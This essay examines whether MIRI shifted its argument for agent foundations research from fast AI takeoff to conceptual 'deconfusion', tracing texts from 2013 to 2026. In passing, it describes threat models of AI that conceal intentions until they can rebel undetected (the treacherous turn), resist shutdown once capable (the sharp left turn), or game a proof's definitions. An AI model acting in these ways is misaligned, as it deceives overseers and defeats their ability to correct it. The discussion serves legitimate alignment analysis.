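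Soares also explained why the name came late. He wrote that he and other senior staff had never been particularly good at explaining what they were doing, and that people who tried to work out MIRI's motives from its papers often misunderstood them badly. He apologised that his own academic papers did a poor job of saying what he had previously been confused about. This is plausible, because a mathematics paper has no natural place for that, but it is also convenient, because it gives readers a reason not to expect much evidence in the papers. His case depends little on this excuse, because he had already given nearly the same reason when writing for the general public in 2015.

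Soares gave an example of the confusion he meant. Intuitively, nobody has to worry that AlphaGo will take over the world, however much computing power it has, because it reasons about a Go board and not about the real world. But Soares could not say what it means for a system to reason about the real world. It cannot mean having a correct picture of physics, since ancient hunter-gatherers reasoned about the world well without one. If it means having a small model of reality, he did not know why a hunter-gatherer's idea of a forest full of spirits should count as one when a chessboard does not. He thought part of the alignment problem lay behind this question, but he could not yet state that part precisely.

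John Maxwell, a reader, replied on LessWrong that MIRI had caused some of the confusion itself. He pointed out that MIRI used "optimization" both for finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function and for an agent's efforts to change the world to suit its preferences, which he thought had little in common. If he was right, MIRI's people were confused about one of their central terms, as Soares had admitted, but a careful reader could reduce that confusion in a single comment.

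The goal in the update's opening sentence is to resolve enough confusion *before* the technology could cause a catastrophe, and later in the text MIRI wrote that "haste is essential". Its reasons were that nobody knew when "humanity's collective deadline" would come, and that many of its staff were "somewhat alarmed by the speed of recent machine learning progress". Both reasons concern how soon dangerous AI will arrive. MIRI's staff disagreed about this, and Soares did not want to commit the institute to a plan that was safe only if AI came soon.

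He also saw a need for haste because he expected deconfusion to be serial work, in which people must clear up some confusions before others. Hiring ten times as many researchers would not make it ten times as fast, so an early start matters even if the deadline is far away. This reason also holds for any takeoff speed, since the work has to be finished before takeoff begins.

The update also relies on the one-try premise, though less openly. Soares asked what it would take to ensure that "the first highly capable optimizers" people find are ones they know how to aim. This assumes that people could not safely learn from a badly aimed first attempt, since otherwise it would be enough to know how to aim a later one. He did not explain there why the first had to be right, but he presumably still had in mind a reason he and Fallenstein had given in 2014, that a superintelligent system could resist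 correction. By 2018 his argument for the research no longer included the intelligence explosion, which they had once used to justify their choice of problems.

### The texts side by side

The table sets out the reasons that MIRI's researchers gave or accepted, with what they wrote about each of the three questions of time.

| Date | Text | Reason for the research | Arrival | Takeoff | One try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
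| December 2014 | Soares and Fallenstein, first version | Designers need theory to justify confidence in a system, and may not get it in the normal course of AI research | Useful whether AI comes in ten years or a hundred | A possible intelligence explosion helps to explain the choice of problems | Mistakes are inevitable, so the system must accept correction |
| Summer 2015 | MIRI, "MIRI's Approach" | Researchers lack concepts they would need even with unlimited computing power | Useful however long AI takes | No strong claims, if "how quickly" refers to takeoff | Trial and error is not enough; designers need high confidence before online testing |
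| By June 2017 | Soares and Fallenstein, revised version | As in 2014, with more stress on theory that only aligned systems require | As in 2014; AI is probably decades away | The explosion is in a footnote; self-improvement remains in the main text | As in 2014 |
| 2017 | Dewey's summary, with Soares's corrections | Designers who do not know what they are doing will make mistakes that are hard to undo | No claim | No claim | People cannot intervene in many systems once these are capable enough |
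| November 2018 | MIRI, research update | Present concepts of optimisation and aiming are too confused | Date uncertain, so "haste is essential" | No claim in the argument for deconfusion | People must know how to aim the first highly capable optimisers |

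## Was the deconfusion case a response to weakening belief in fast takeoff?

A critic could say that the intelligence explosion had dropped out of MIRI's argument by 2018 because people had stopped believing in fast takeoff. This explanation works only if the doubts came before the change and mattered to MIRI's staff or to someone they had to persuade. It is hard to say when the doubts began, because one prominent critic had been raising them for ten years.

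### Ten years of doubt

That critic was Hanson, who first argued with Yudkowsky about takeoff in late 2008. In June 2011 they debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street. The question was whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had controlled of theirs. Hanson's summary, quoted in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, was that one team was "quite unlikely" to find an innovation that took it from tiny to ruling the world within a few weeks. (He reckoned that he had won the audience over, but thought this proved little, because contrarians usually win such debates.)

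According to LessWrong's page on *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, MIRI published the whole debate as an e-book in 2013, and Hanson added another post in 2014. So MIRI's staff knew the main objections to their forecast before they wrote their research agenda. They had also made those objections easier for others to find, and they don't seem to have felt very threatened by them.

The argument had gone quiet by August 2017, when Hanson (2017) complained in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* that AI risk had become "something of an industry" while almost nobody was discussing how likely "foom" was, his and Yudkowsky's word for a fast local takeoff. He still thought foom was the main reason for society to worry about AI so early. He argued that firms and cities are already more powerful than any individual, yet law, competition and social norms keep most of them under control. People also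 have good reason to be careful with a system because they bear much of the harm if they lose control of it. These checks would fail only if one small project could outgrow everyone else put together, and safety would then depend on how that project had designed its system at the start. Hanson concluded that if foom is improbable, working on AI risk now may be worth much less.

This challenge did lead people to look for other arguments. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a reply drafted the same month but posted later, gave reasons for urgency that did not depend on foom. In the comments, a reader pointed out that Paul Christiano, who had worked on the tiling paper with Yudkowsky, thought alignment was urgent even though he did not think foom was highly likely.

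Then three pieces appeared within two days. On 23 February 2018 the research group AI Impacts published *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review of the reasons for expecting a jump. The group measured a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate a single advance achieves. Jumps worth more than about ten years seemed rare in the history of technology, and the group had verified only around five. It then considered arguments that AI was likely to be an exception. One was that AI would help to improve AI, but the group answered that feedback loops are common and very rarely move fast and far enough to dominate the world. It found none of the arguments convincing, though it called the question open.

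The next day Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, introduced the collection and remarked that years of debate had changed few minds. On the same day Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that before anyone builds general AI, somebody will build a slightly worse version that already transforms the world. In the slow takeoff he described, world output doubles over some four-year period (growth of about 19 per cent a year) before it first doubles within a single year.

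Christiano did not deny that AI progress would eventually explode. He thought most people working on alignment agreed that progress would be extremely fast once AI reached human level, but disagreed about how much the world would have changed by then. So the belief that weakened in 2018 was narrower than the word "takeoff" suggests.

Some readers did change their minds. One commented on the LessWrong copy of *Will AI See Sudden Progress?* that it had moved them "quite strongly towards continuous takeoff", though from a position of ignorance.

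By May 2019 the change was clear enough for someone to write its history. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, took Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as the model of the older argument. He thought Bostrom needed a sudden jump in ability to support three of his claims:

- One AI system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.
- Developers could not solve alignment by trial and error.
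- An AI might behave well until it was strong enough to stop, which Bostrom called a "treacherous turn". Without a jump, people would probably see weaker systems try this and fail.

Christiano and Grace had dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capabilities but still worried about alignment, while others now argued from misuse, war between great powers or the effects of competition. Adamczewski found that writers had generally worked out the newer arguments in less detail than the older ones. He also found it hard to tell which arguments actually motivated people.

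MIRI published its deconfusion case nine months after the posts of February 2018 and six months before Adamczewski's essay, which fits the critic's claim that the case was a response to weakening belief in fast takeoff. But Adamczewski was writing about reasons to worry about AI at all, which need not be reasons to study logic and decision theory. A commenter on his summary wrote that one early concern, whether an agent that modifies itself can keep its values and trust itself, "has nothing to do with sudden growth". That is true of the puzzle itself but a little too strong overall, since Yudkowsky had wanted proofs partly because he expected such an agent to change too quickly for people to check.

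### Yudkowsky did not change his mind

Yudkowsky adjusted his argument for fast takeoff. By 2017 he was treating self-improvement as one part of a broader question about how AI's abilities grow with more resources and effort. He had been impressed by how fast Go programs improved without rewriting themselves. But he did not give up the conclusion. In September 2021 he answered Christiano's essay passage by passage in an online chat, and the two then argued about it directly (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021).

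He expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until everybody suddenly died. He thought no period of spectacular growth would come first, because regulation and bureaucracy would keep the earlier systems from having much effect on output. He granted that any final system would have precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology must have even 10 per cent of the impact. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of what is in a human brain but have not got a tenth of the way to the moon.

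Yudkowsky also thought that a smooth increase in ability could produce an abrupt change in behaviour. Suppose an AI can hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It does nothing suspicious, because they would catch it. When it improves slightly and can hide everything, it rebels. The operators see no small rebellion beforehand, though its ability to deceive them has grown steadily.

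Someone who still believed this in 2021 would not have thought in 2018 that his forecast had failed and needed rescuing. This is the best evidence that the deconfusion case was not a retreat from a refuted prediction, but it covers only one person, and several staff members wrote the 2018 update together. MIRI also depended on donors and recruits, some of whom may have found Christiano persuasive, so its staff could have kept believing in fast takeoff but stopped mentioning it to people who didn't.

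### Fast takeoff in 2026

Opinion has since become more complicated. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) judges that Christiano "has been vindicated" in predicting a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky originally did. But he also reports that many AI safety researchers, including Christiano in non-public talks and writing, now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress explodes without more chips. Ngo does not expect this himself. *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, treats systems that can fully build their own successors as a serious prospect that might make it harder for people to keep control.

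Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether this feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if nobody added more researchers or computing power. In their basic model, better algorithms affect later research in two ways. They directly make further discoveries easier or harder, and they produce more capable AI, which then helps with the research. The condition for acceleration is

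direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

Each effect is the percentage change that follows from a change of 1 per cent. If the total is below 1, growth slows as the easier discoveries run out. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below 1, so an acceleration would have to come largely from AI doing research.

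Cunningham and colleagues measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculated that, for the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent. So the loop is not yet sustaining itself, but it has been getting stronger, and they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. In July two of them had called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and said they could not exclude an extended and rapid acceleration.

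It will also be hard to tell when AI crosses the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar condition but adds a delay between an improvement and its effect on later research, so AI can cross the threshold some time before anyone notices. AI can also improve quickly for other reasons, so rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

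AI progress so far has looked more like what Christiano described in the old debate about takeoff, but an intelligence explosion may still follow. It wouldn't have to be local to one company, since several with similar systems could go through it together.

The revival of belief in fast takeoff offers a test. If supporters of agent foundations adopted the deconfusion case only because fast takeoff had become an embarrassment, they now have an incentive to argue from fast takeoff again. Still, no measurement made in 2026 can show why people at MIRI wrote what they did in 2018.

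### Five explanations

The change in MIRI's argument has at least five possible explanations, and each leads one to expect different texts.

1. *The argument from confusion was a later defence.* It should be missing or marginal until people doubt fast takeoff and prominent soon afterwards, while the research stays the same.
2. *It was the original reason, and only the name came late.* The same reason should appear in texts from before the doubts, and it should explain the choice of problems without help from takeoff.
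3. *MIRI had both reasons from the start and shifted the emphasis.* Early texts should contain both, and takeoff should fade from later ones without anybody renouncing it.
4. *MIRI stopped planning to build AI and set out to inform whoever does.* Its reasons should change at about the time it gave up the plan, and the later texts should be useful to other developers.
5. *Different people were writing for different readers.* Each author should be fairly consistent over the years, and the changes should coincide with changes of staff or audience.

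The simplest version of the later-defence reading is wrong. Yudkowsky appealed to conceptual progress in 2013, and in 2015 Soares justified the research by pointing to missing concepts and said he had no strong views about how quickly AI would reach superintelligence. Neither can have invented these reasons in response to posts that appeared in 2018.

A critic could still make the weaker claim that MIRI already had the argument from confusion and promoted it when takeoff became a liability. The best evidence for this is the revised research agenda, which had moved the intelligence explosion to a footnote by June 2017, before Christiano's essay but long after Hanson's first objections. But there is no sign that Soares and Fallenstein made the change because of doubts about takeoff.

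If confusion was the original reason, it has to explain why MIRI spent so long on agents that reason by formal proof. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician prominent in MIRI's later research, thinks it does. He says MIRI used these agents because they were the ones it could say most about at the time, and that its researchers cared about agency in general. Outsiders saw how little proof-based agents resemble real AI and wrongly concluded that MIRI expected AI to work that way. This is a reasonable account of the work Garrabrant knew best, but the reason Yudkowsky gave in 2013, when he was choosing the problems, was that errors would add up over many unchecked rewrites. What Yudkowsky wrote then should count for more than a colleague's later reconstruction.

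John Wentworth, who does similar research outside MIRI, disagreed with Garrabrant on a related point. He accepted that some vision of a general theory of agency had always been behind MIRI's work, but he did not think developing it had been the main aim for most of MIRI's history, because someone aiming straight at such a theory would not have focused so heavily on self-reference. He added that he would have followed a path much more like MIRI's if he had expected self-reference to be the main obstacle. A machine that rewrites itself has to reason about itself, so MIRI's long interest in self-reference suggests that the expectation of an intelligence explosion did influence which problems it chose.

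This fits the idea that MIRI had two reasons from the start. Yudkowsky gave both when he announced the tiling paper, and so did Soares and Fallenstein in the first version of their agenda. It also fits a gradual change in the research. According to Garrabrant, agent foundations focused on self-reference in 2014, then on agents that are part of the world they reason about, and later on abstraction. So the problems were slightly less constant than the critic supposes, and the research moved away from the topic most closely tied to the intelligence explosion. The researchers may have been losing confidence in the takeoff case, or they may only have got as far as they could with self-reference.

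This explanation would fit almost any mixture of texts. It also doesn't account for the shift in emphasis, so doubts about takeoff could still be the cause.

The two reasons may not be independent. AI Impacts considered one argument for a jump, that intelligence is simple and people might discover it in a few steps or even one. Somebody who believes this will expect a sudden takeoff, and will also expect a small group of theorists to be able to understand agency. If AI instead improves through thousands of small advances, both expectations are less plausible. Deconfusion would then have been a poor way to defend agent foundations against doubts about takeoff, because some of the same doubts apply to it.

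The dates give some support to the change of plan. Yudkowsky expected MIRI or something like it to build the first superintelligence until at least about 2013, and by 2018 the staff were writing about confusions that could hinder anyone who built one. To design its own machine, MIRI would have needed a theory for that machine, but to advise other builders it had to show them what they were missing. Ngo thinks MIRI valued understanding intelligence mainly as a way to build aligned AI from scratch, but he is now enthusiastic about agent foundations as a way to align neural networks that other people would build anyway.

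However, MIRI also announced in the 2018 update that it would keep most new results private by default, which is odd given that it had just decided to inform the world. The plan also depended on a local takeoff, so MIRI may have dropped the plan when it stopped expecting one. In that case, the change of plan would itself be a response to weakening belief in takeoff.

The case for a change of authors and readers is stronger. Garrabrant divides MIRI's agent foundations research into three eras, named after Yudkowsky (2001 to 2013), Fallenstein (2014 to 2016) and himself (from 2017). The people involved changed almost completely from one era to the next. Much of the apparent switch disappears if we follow individual authors over time. Yudkowsky defended fast takeoff in 2008, 2013 and 2021, and Soares argued from missing concepts in 2015 and 2018. The main exception is the agenda of December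 2014, in which Soares and Fallenstein appealed to the intelligence explosion.

Garrabrant recalls that MIRI's papers were always more about AI than the ideas behind them were, and that this bias shrank once the research had stable funding and alignment no longer depended mainly on it. He believes that *Embedded Agency*, MIRI's main exposition of the subject in 2018, did not mention AI until it was edited. If he is right, MIRI wrote the reasons in its publications partly for outsiders. A defender of MIRI might welcome this explanation for the early passages about takeoff, but it also applies to the later passages about deconfusion.

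The research hardly changed while the reason given for it did. Critics find this more suspicious than anything else, but it is weak evidence, because researchers would have kept the same problems whether they were rationalising or had two sincere reasons for choosing them. A problem that only one of the reasons supports would be stronger evidence, and the closest example is the slow move away from self-reference.

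Most likely, MIRI had both reasons from early on, and different people stressed different ones to different readers. Doubts about fast takeoff may have affected what they stressed, though how likely that is depends largely on when the doubts began to matter.

### What difference does the date make?

The probabilities in the following calculation are invented, so only the way the answer changes matters. Suppose someone first thinks it equally likely that MIRI relied on the argument from confusion because of doubts about fast takeoff, or that it would have relied on the argument anyway. She then reads what Soares wrote in 2015.

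If the doubts began to matter only in 2018, they cannot explain a post from 2015. She still gives such a post a probability of 0.1, because MIRI might have published one for another reason. If the doubts had mattered since 2008, MIRI would have had seven years to adapt, so she raises the probability to 0.5. If MIRI would have argued from confusion anyway, she puts the probability at 0.6, whenever the doubts began to matter.

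| | Doubts mattered from 2018 | Doubts mattered from 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the 2015 post if MIRI was responding to doubts | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the 2015 post if it was not | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Resulting probability that MIRI was responding to doubts | 0.1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 14% | 0.5 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 45% |

The post is strong evidence in MIRI's favour if the later date is right, but if the earlier one is right, she learns almost nothing from it and stays close to the 50 per cent she started with. If she thinks the two dates are equally likely, she ends at about 33 per cent.

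She should be careful about adding more texts as evidence in the same way. The revised agenda and the 2015 post share an author, so the post is weaker evidence than it would be if someone unconnected to the agenda had written it. It is weaker still if its disclaimer about speed was about how soon advanced AI would arrive, not how fast takeoff would be.

Neither date is quite right. Hanson had raised his objections by 2008, but an objection puts no pressure on an institute until people whose support it needs take it seriously. For years MIRI simply argued back, and as late as 2017 Hanson could find hardly anyone discussing the question. This favours a date near 2018, at least for doubts within AI safety. Outside it, many academics and donors may have found the intelligence explosion far-fetched without reading Hanson, and MIRI was writing for such people by 2014. They would have had little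 reason to publish their doubts, so the published debate is a poor guide to when MIRI first encountered them.

### Documents that would settle more

MIRI's private papers could probably narrow this down. Internal plans from 2013 to 2018 might show when it gave up the idea of building its own AI, and whether a changed view of takeoff was the reason. Dated drafts of the revised agenda, and any reviewers' comments, might show why the intelligence explosion went into a footnote.

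Grant applications would be especially useful, because in them MIRI had to justify its work to people who could refuse to fund it. If MIRI argued from takeoff until a funder objected, and from confusion afterwards, the critic would be largely right. If it gave both reasons throughout, to sympathetic and sceptical donors alike, even the milder charge would fail.

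## Does the deconfusion case still depend on takeoff speed?

Whether the deconfusion case needs a fast takeoff doesn't depend on MIRI's motives. To find out, a reader can ask which of its premises would be harder to believe if takeoff lasted ten years.

The 2018 update gives reasons to think that people are confused about agency, that they may build AI with unintended goals as a result, and that research can reduce the confusion. This doesn't explain why developers couldn't build a flawed system, notice the flaw and learn from it. Nor does it explain why they couldn't leave the confusion for others to clear up. To show that alignment depends on agent foundations research, a supporter also needs these premises:

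1. Developers will not be able to correct a flawed AI by trial and error.
2. Ordinary AI research will not supply the missing understanding in time.
3. AI assistants will not supply it either, or people will not be able to rely on what they supply.
4. Researchers who work on the confusion directly can clear up enough of it in time, and developers will use the results.

Takeoff speed makes no difference to the claims about confusion and unintended goals. But premises 1 to 3 all get weaker as takeoff slows, because developers have more systems to learn from, more people have a reason to study them, and AI assistants have longer to help. A slow takeoff therefore makes the research less likely to be necessary. It also strengthens premise 4, because the research is more likely to succeed. MIRI hoped to resolve enough confusion "in time to port the understanding to those who will need it", and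 a slow takeoff would allow more time for that.

### How much can trial and error fix?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how speed affects premise 1. Suppose developers study each generation of AI before building the next, and each time have a 30 per cent chance of finding any given dangerous flaw. But some share of these flaws, *u*, cannot be seen until a system is too powerful to correct. After *n* generations, the chance that a flaw remains is

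*u* + (1 − *u*) × 0.7ⁿ

If *u* is 20 per cent, the chance falls from 100 per cent with no rounds of learning to 39 per cent after four rounds and just over 20 per cent after sixteen. Further rounds barely reduce it. A slow takeoff helps people find only the flaws that show up in weaker systems.

To defend deconfusion at any takeoff speed, a supporter has to argue that many dangerous flaws will stay hidden in weaker systems and that theory would help people avoid them.

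### Getting it right without a failed attempt

In 2018 one supporter of MIRI's agenda described it as an attempt to formalise "zero-shot reasoning", which means carrying out a complex and unfamiliar plan correctly on the first try. People usually need a few tries. They come closest to succeeding on the first in mathematics, where someone can check an entirely new proof step by step. Intel now uses similar methods on its chips, after its engineers missed a division error in its Pentium processor.

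The supporter argued that being very careful is not enough. A plan with twenty parts, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of working, has a 98 per cent chance of working overall. But if three of the parts actually have an 80 per cent chance, because of cases nobody thought of, the plan's chance falls to about 50 per cent. People who recheck the plan may overlook the same cases.

On this reading, the case for agent foundations clearly depends on takeoff speed. The supporter thought the work would probably be unhelpful if takeoff was slow, and put the probability of a slow takeoff at about 20 per cent. The supporter was about 85 per cent confident that people would need a theory of zero-shot reasoning before they could build a self-improving AI that they knew to be safe, but only about 20 per cent confident that they would need one for an earlier AI capable of a decisive act to make the world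 safer. Asked why a slow takeoff would matter so much, the supporter replied that no single group could then easily dominate the rest, and that a more stable society that already had advanced AI could take its time over the remaining problem.

A critic doubted that AI needed such a theory even to improve itself. The critic argued that a mistaken change would probably make an AI worse at its work without giving it a disastrous new goal, and that the AI could test the change on a copy first. Over long periods, it would stay on course by correcting itself repeatedly. Another reader worried that if an AI made a mistake in changing how it evaluates changes, it might no longer regard the change as a mistake and so would not undo it. A slow takeoff helps with this only if people or other AIs keep checking the AI from outside.

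The zero-shot reading resembles Yudkowsky's 2013 argument for proofs about machines that rewrite themselves, but the supporter presented the reading as a personal view, not as MIRI's. In its own account that year, MIRI had the more modest aim of giving future developers "an unobstructed view of the problem". That could be worth having even if the developers get several attempts.

### Would a slow takeoff favour work on neural networks?

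Critics on AI safety forums have argued that a slow takeoff shifts the best technical work towards neural networks. People would have more than one chance, and many alignment problems would appear first in commercial systems that were not yet dangerous. Companies would have reason to fix those problems, because they want AI that does what they tell it to. In a fast takeoff, the danger might never look much more obvious than it does now, and people worried about catastrophe would have to do most of the alignment research themselves.

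One reply is based on the idea of an "alignment tax", the extra money, computing and time needed to build a system safely. If safety adds 1 per cent to the cost of training, every company might accept it. If it takes a hundred times as much computing and three more years of tests, few will. In a fast takeoff, a careful project might be far enough ahead to accept a high alignment tax and still finish first, but in a slow takeoff with many competitors it probably could not. The critics' argument is therefore strongest if agent foundations would lead only to ways of building AI with a high alignment tax.

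MIRI's 2018 plans leave it uncertain whether the case still depends on takeoff speed. MIRI thought its results might resemble interval arithmetic, in which a computer calculates a lower and an upper bound for each answer. This tells the user how large the error could be, though it doesn't make the computer faster. Developers could add something similar to their existing methods. But MIRI was also looking for new foundations for optimisation as an alternative to gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. It wasn't trying to match gradient descent's speed or ease of use, so companies in a slow takeoff would have little reason to switch.

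The critics may also be confusing a slow takeoff with an early one. Yudkowsky himself came to think agent foundations would take too long to make much difference, but his reason was that he expected advanced AI to arrive soon.

A slow takeoff might also be a reason to do the research later. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* includes an argument that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. If so, theorists might do better to wait until they have more advanced systems to study. MIRI's view that people must clear up some confusions before they can begin on others is a reason not to wait, but only if researchers can make real progress without those systems.

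### A point of no return

The one-try premise can hold at any takeoff speed, because some system will be the first that could take control if its goals led it to.

This doesn't yet show that people need theory. MIRI often compares alignment without deconfusion to trying to land on the Moon without calculus or Newton's mechanics. The first astronauts to land there, in July 1969, also had to avoid a serious failure. But two months earlier the crew of Apollo 10 had rehearsed most of the mission and flown a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. A slow takeoff would allow similar rehearsals, with systems only slightly weaker than the first dangerous one.

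The comparison also supports MIRI's case, because the engineers could use physics to work out what Apollo 10 had left untested. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI's behaviour changes when it becomes able to take over. If Yudkowsky is right that an AI might conceal its intentions until it could conceal them completely, even a rehearsal with a nearly identical system could give misleading results.

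### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares gave another reason to expect rehearsals to mislead. He thinks an AI's abilities will at some point extend far beyond the situations in its training, while its good behaviour will not. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

Soares imagines a team that trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue goals described in English, lets designated characters remove it from a game, and answers moral questions well, so the team decides that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes able to master subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. What it has learned about thinking accurately still works, because the same principles apply everywhere. But it stops being willing to be shut down, because it now understands that being shut down would interfere with almost anything it might want. Accurate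 thinking is compatible with many different goals, so nothing comparable pulls the AI towards the goals its makers intended. Soares compares this to human evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people intelligent enough to invent condoms.

Soares says he is not talking about an AI that rewrites itself. Humans far outstripped chimpanzees without being able to redesign their own brains. But he does expect a single team's AI to leap far enough ahead to threaten the world more or less by itself, and its alignment to fail "in the same stroke". He considers the objection that a government would already have a slightly weaker AI able to restrain it, and answers that the arrival of humans sharply changed what animals could do, such as how high they could fly and how much they could carry. So Soares removed self-improvement from the argument but kept the sudden, local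 jump. (He allowed for a longer period of danger than a few days, since he thought people would probably kill themselves by accident "within a few years" of having general AI.)

According to *Sharp Left Turn*, a defence of the post, readers often miss that Soares was proposing a mechanism and not just reporting that abilities generalise better than alignment. The mechanism could operate without a jump, for example if an AI's abilities outgrew its good behaviour over five years. But then its developers would probably see small failures first, unless the AI hid them.

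Christiano thinks evolution's result will be much easier to avoid than Yudkowsky does. One reason to agree with him is that evolution did nothing to prevent it, whereas developers can train an AI on cases where the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different actions. They can also have another AI of nearly the same ability help supervise it. They will have such a supervisor if progress is gradual, but perhaps not if a single system leaps ahead. So even if the difference between abilities and goals exists at any speed, it is much more dangerous in a fast takeoff.

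### Targets that fail under pressure

Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) makes an argument that depends on how strongly an AI optimises, not on how quickly it became able to. He began with a story about a Soviet factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number it produced, and nails like lumps of steel when they rewarded it for total weight. The story illustrates Goodhart's law, since each target had been a reasonable guide to useful production until the factory had a strong incentive to maximise it.

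If people train an AI by labelling its actions good or bad, it may learn to make things look good to them. A weak system might produce the equivalent of mediocre restaurant food that photographs well. A very powerful one might produce an entire world that looks wonderful but has nothing of value behind its appearance.

Wentworth thinks that better concepts can prevent this. Suppose an engineer wants to stop an electronic device from leaking secrets by radio, so she makes sure that the radio signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. This isn't enough. If the internal signal *X* is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the device leaks *X*², the correlation is exactly zero. But an eavesdropper who picks up a 0 knows that *X* was 0. The engineer should instead require zero mutual information, where

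mutual information = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) p(y))]

The mutual information between the two signals is zero only if an eavesdropper, however clever, can learn nothing about the internal signal from the leaked one. Wentworth calls a definition this robust a "True Name", and hopes to find True Names for optimisation, goals and other parts of agency.

He says explicitly that the failures he fears would look fine at first glance, even leaving aside whether the first general AI takes off too fast for people to try again. This is the best argument for a large *u*. If people judge an AI by how good its results look, extra years of testing will not reveal which results only look good.

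However, Wentworth admits that competitive markets and reputations solved the nail problem long before anyone had a mathematical theory of either. He adds that people repeatedly got markets and encryption wrong, often with disastrous effects. But they survived those mistakes and learned from them. His examples show that people need theory in advance only if alignment failures are much harder to recover from or notice than those were. In a slow takeoff, the early failures should be smaller, and people may discover some of them later when they have better information. His argument shows that robust definitions would be valuable at any takeoff speed, but not that they are necessary.

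### Checking the work of AI assistants

A slow takeoff would give people longer to use AI for alignment research, which directly challenges premise 3. In recent years supporters of agent foundations have replied that people will still need theory to judge what the AI produces. In one forum discussion, a participant imagined that developers build AI good enough to help with alignment, governments then halt work on superintelligence, and the AI is assigned to solve the remaining problems quickly. In that scenario, people who already understood agent foundations could supervise the AI better.

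A computer can check whether a proof's conclusion follows from its assumptions, but checking whether the definitions in the proof mean what people want them to is much harder. An AI might correctly prove that its successor will never "deceive" anyone, using a definition of deception that leaves out the most dangerous kinds. A human reader would need a fairly clear concept of deception to notice the omission, even if she could never have found the proof herself.

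This argument works *better* in a slow takeoff, because in a fast one people would have no time to read the proofs. It also has a precedent in the 2014 agenda, in which Soares and Fallenstein prioritized problems that people couldn't safely hand over to an AI.

The participant's main critic thought it the most persuasive current argument for agent foundations but was still hesitant. If governments are going to halt AI development, researchers could wait for the halt and then start projects that take many years. How much today's theory would help also depends on whether the remaining work needs new concepts or mostly the patient use of existing ones. It depends too on how quickly people stop being able to follow ideas more advanced than their own. If they lose track almost at once, a little more theory beforehand will not help much.

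### Did supporters avoid the question by claiming less?

One way to make an argument independent of takeoff speed is to weaken its claim. The four cases that Rice and Manheim distinguished show how strong the claim is in each version.

| Case | What the research would produce | Is it necessary for alignment? | How takeoff speed matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful understanding, for example of how flawed decision procedures could make AI unsafe | No | It affects whether other research would be more useful |
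| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, perhaps without a finished theory | Yes | More time lets people learn from experience or from AI assistants |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up | Yes | As for deconfusion; competitors must also choose the new design |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to foresee how any agent will behave | Yes | As for deconfusion, but developers could apply the theory to existing designs |

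Rice and Manheim use logic to distinguish precise specification from prediction. Let P(*x*) mean that people can understand and predict an advanced AI *x* well enough to be satisfied with it. Precise specification requires a theory that makes P(*x*) true of at least one AI, while prediction requires a theory that makes it true of every AI. Prediction is much harder to achieve, but it would be more useful in a slow takeoff with many competitors, because nobody would have to persuade them all to build the same kind of machine. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for prediction, though Wentworth did.

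They also give three conditions for agent foundations to be promising: AI safety matters, research on making machine learning safe is unlikely to succeed, and at least one of the three stronger cases is right. Takeoff speed is not one of these conditions, but it affects the second. Much of the research on making machine learning safe involves finding and fixing faults in existing systems, and it is more likely to succeed if there are many such systems before the dangerous ones.

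Deconfusion requires less of the research than precise specification does, but Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that an imprecise theory would not help much with alignment. He thought too many steps separate such a theory from a working system, and that it could go wrong at each one.

People at MIRI still claimed that the research was necessary. In 2018 Demski wrote that AI safety work seemed "fairly hopeless" while people remained so confused about agency, and Salamon thought that without progress on these confusions humanity "sure seems kinda sunk". The 2018 case appears independent of takeoff speed mainly because MIRI left premises 1 to 3 largely unstated.

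Researchers still differ in how much they claim. Dovetail's *Deconfusion* reports that people in the field tend to think robust solutions will require deeper deconfusion first. But Dovetail's *How theory can help AI safety* makes the more modest point that theory can help at different levels, and acknowledges that the field has trouble explaining how.

### Useful at any speed, or necessary at any speed?

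Agent foundations could easily be useful at any takeoff speed. Better concepts might help people interpret a failed test, recognise a bad target or catch a mistake in an AI's proposal. This may be enough to justify some funding, but it doesn't show that the research should have priority. If supporters offered this claim of usefulness to replace a failed argument from fast takeoff, it would also be ad hoc in Lakatos's first sense. People who prefer to study neural networks already agree that some theory is useful, so the new claim wouldn't rule out anything they expect.

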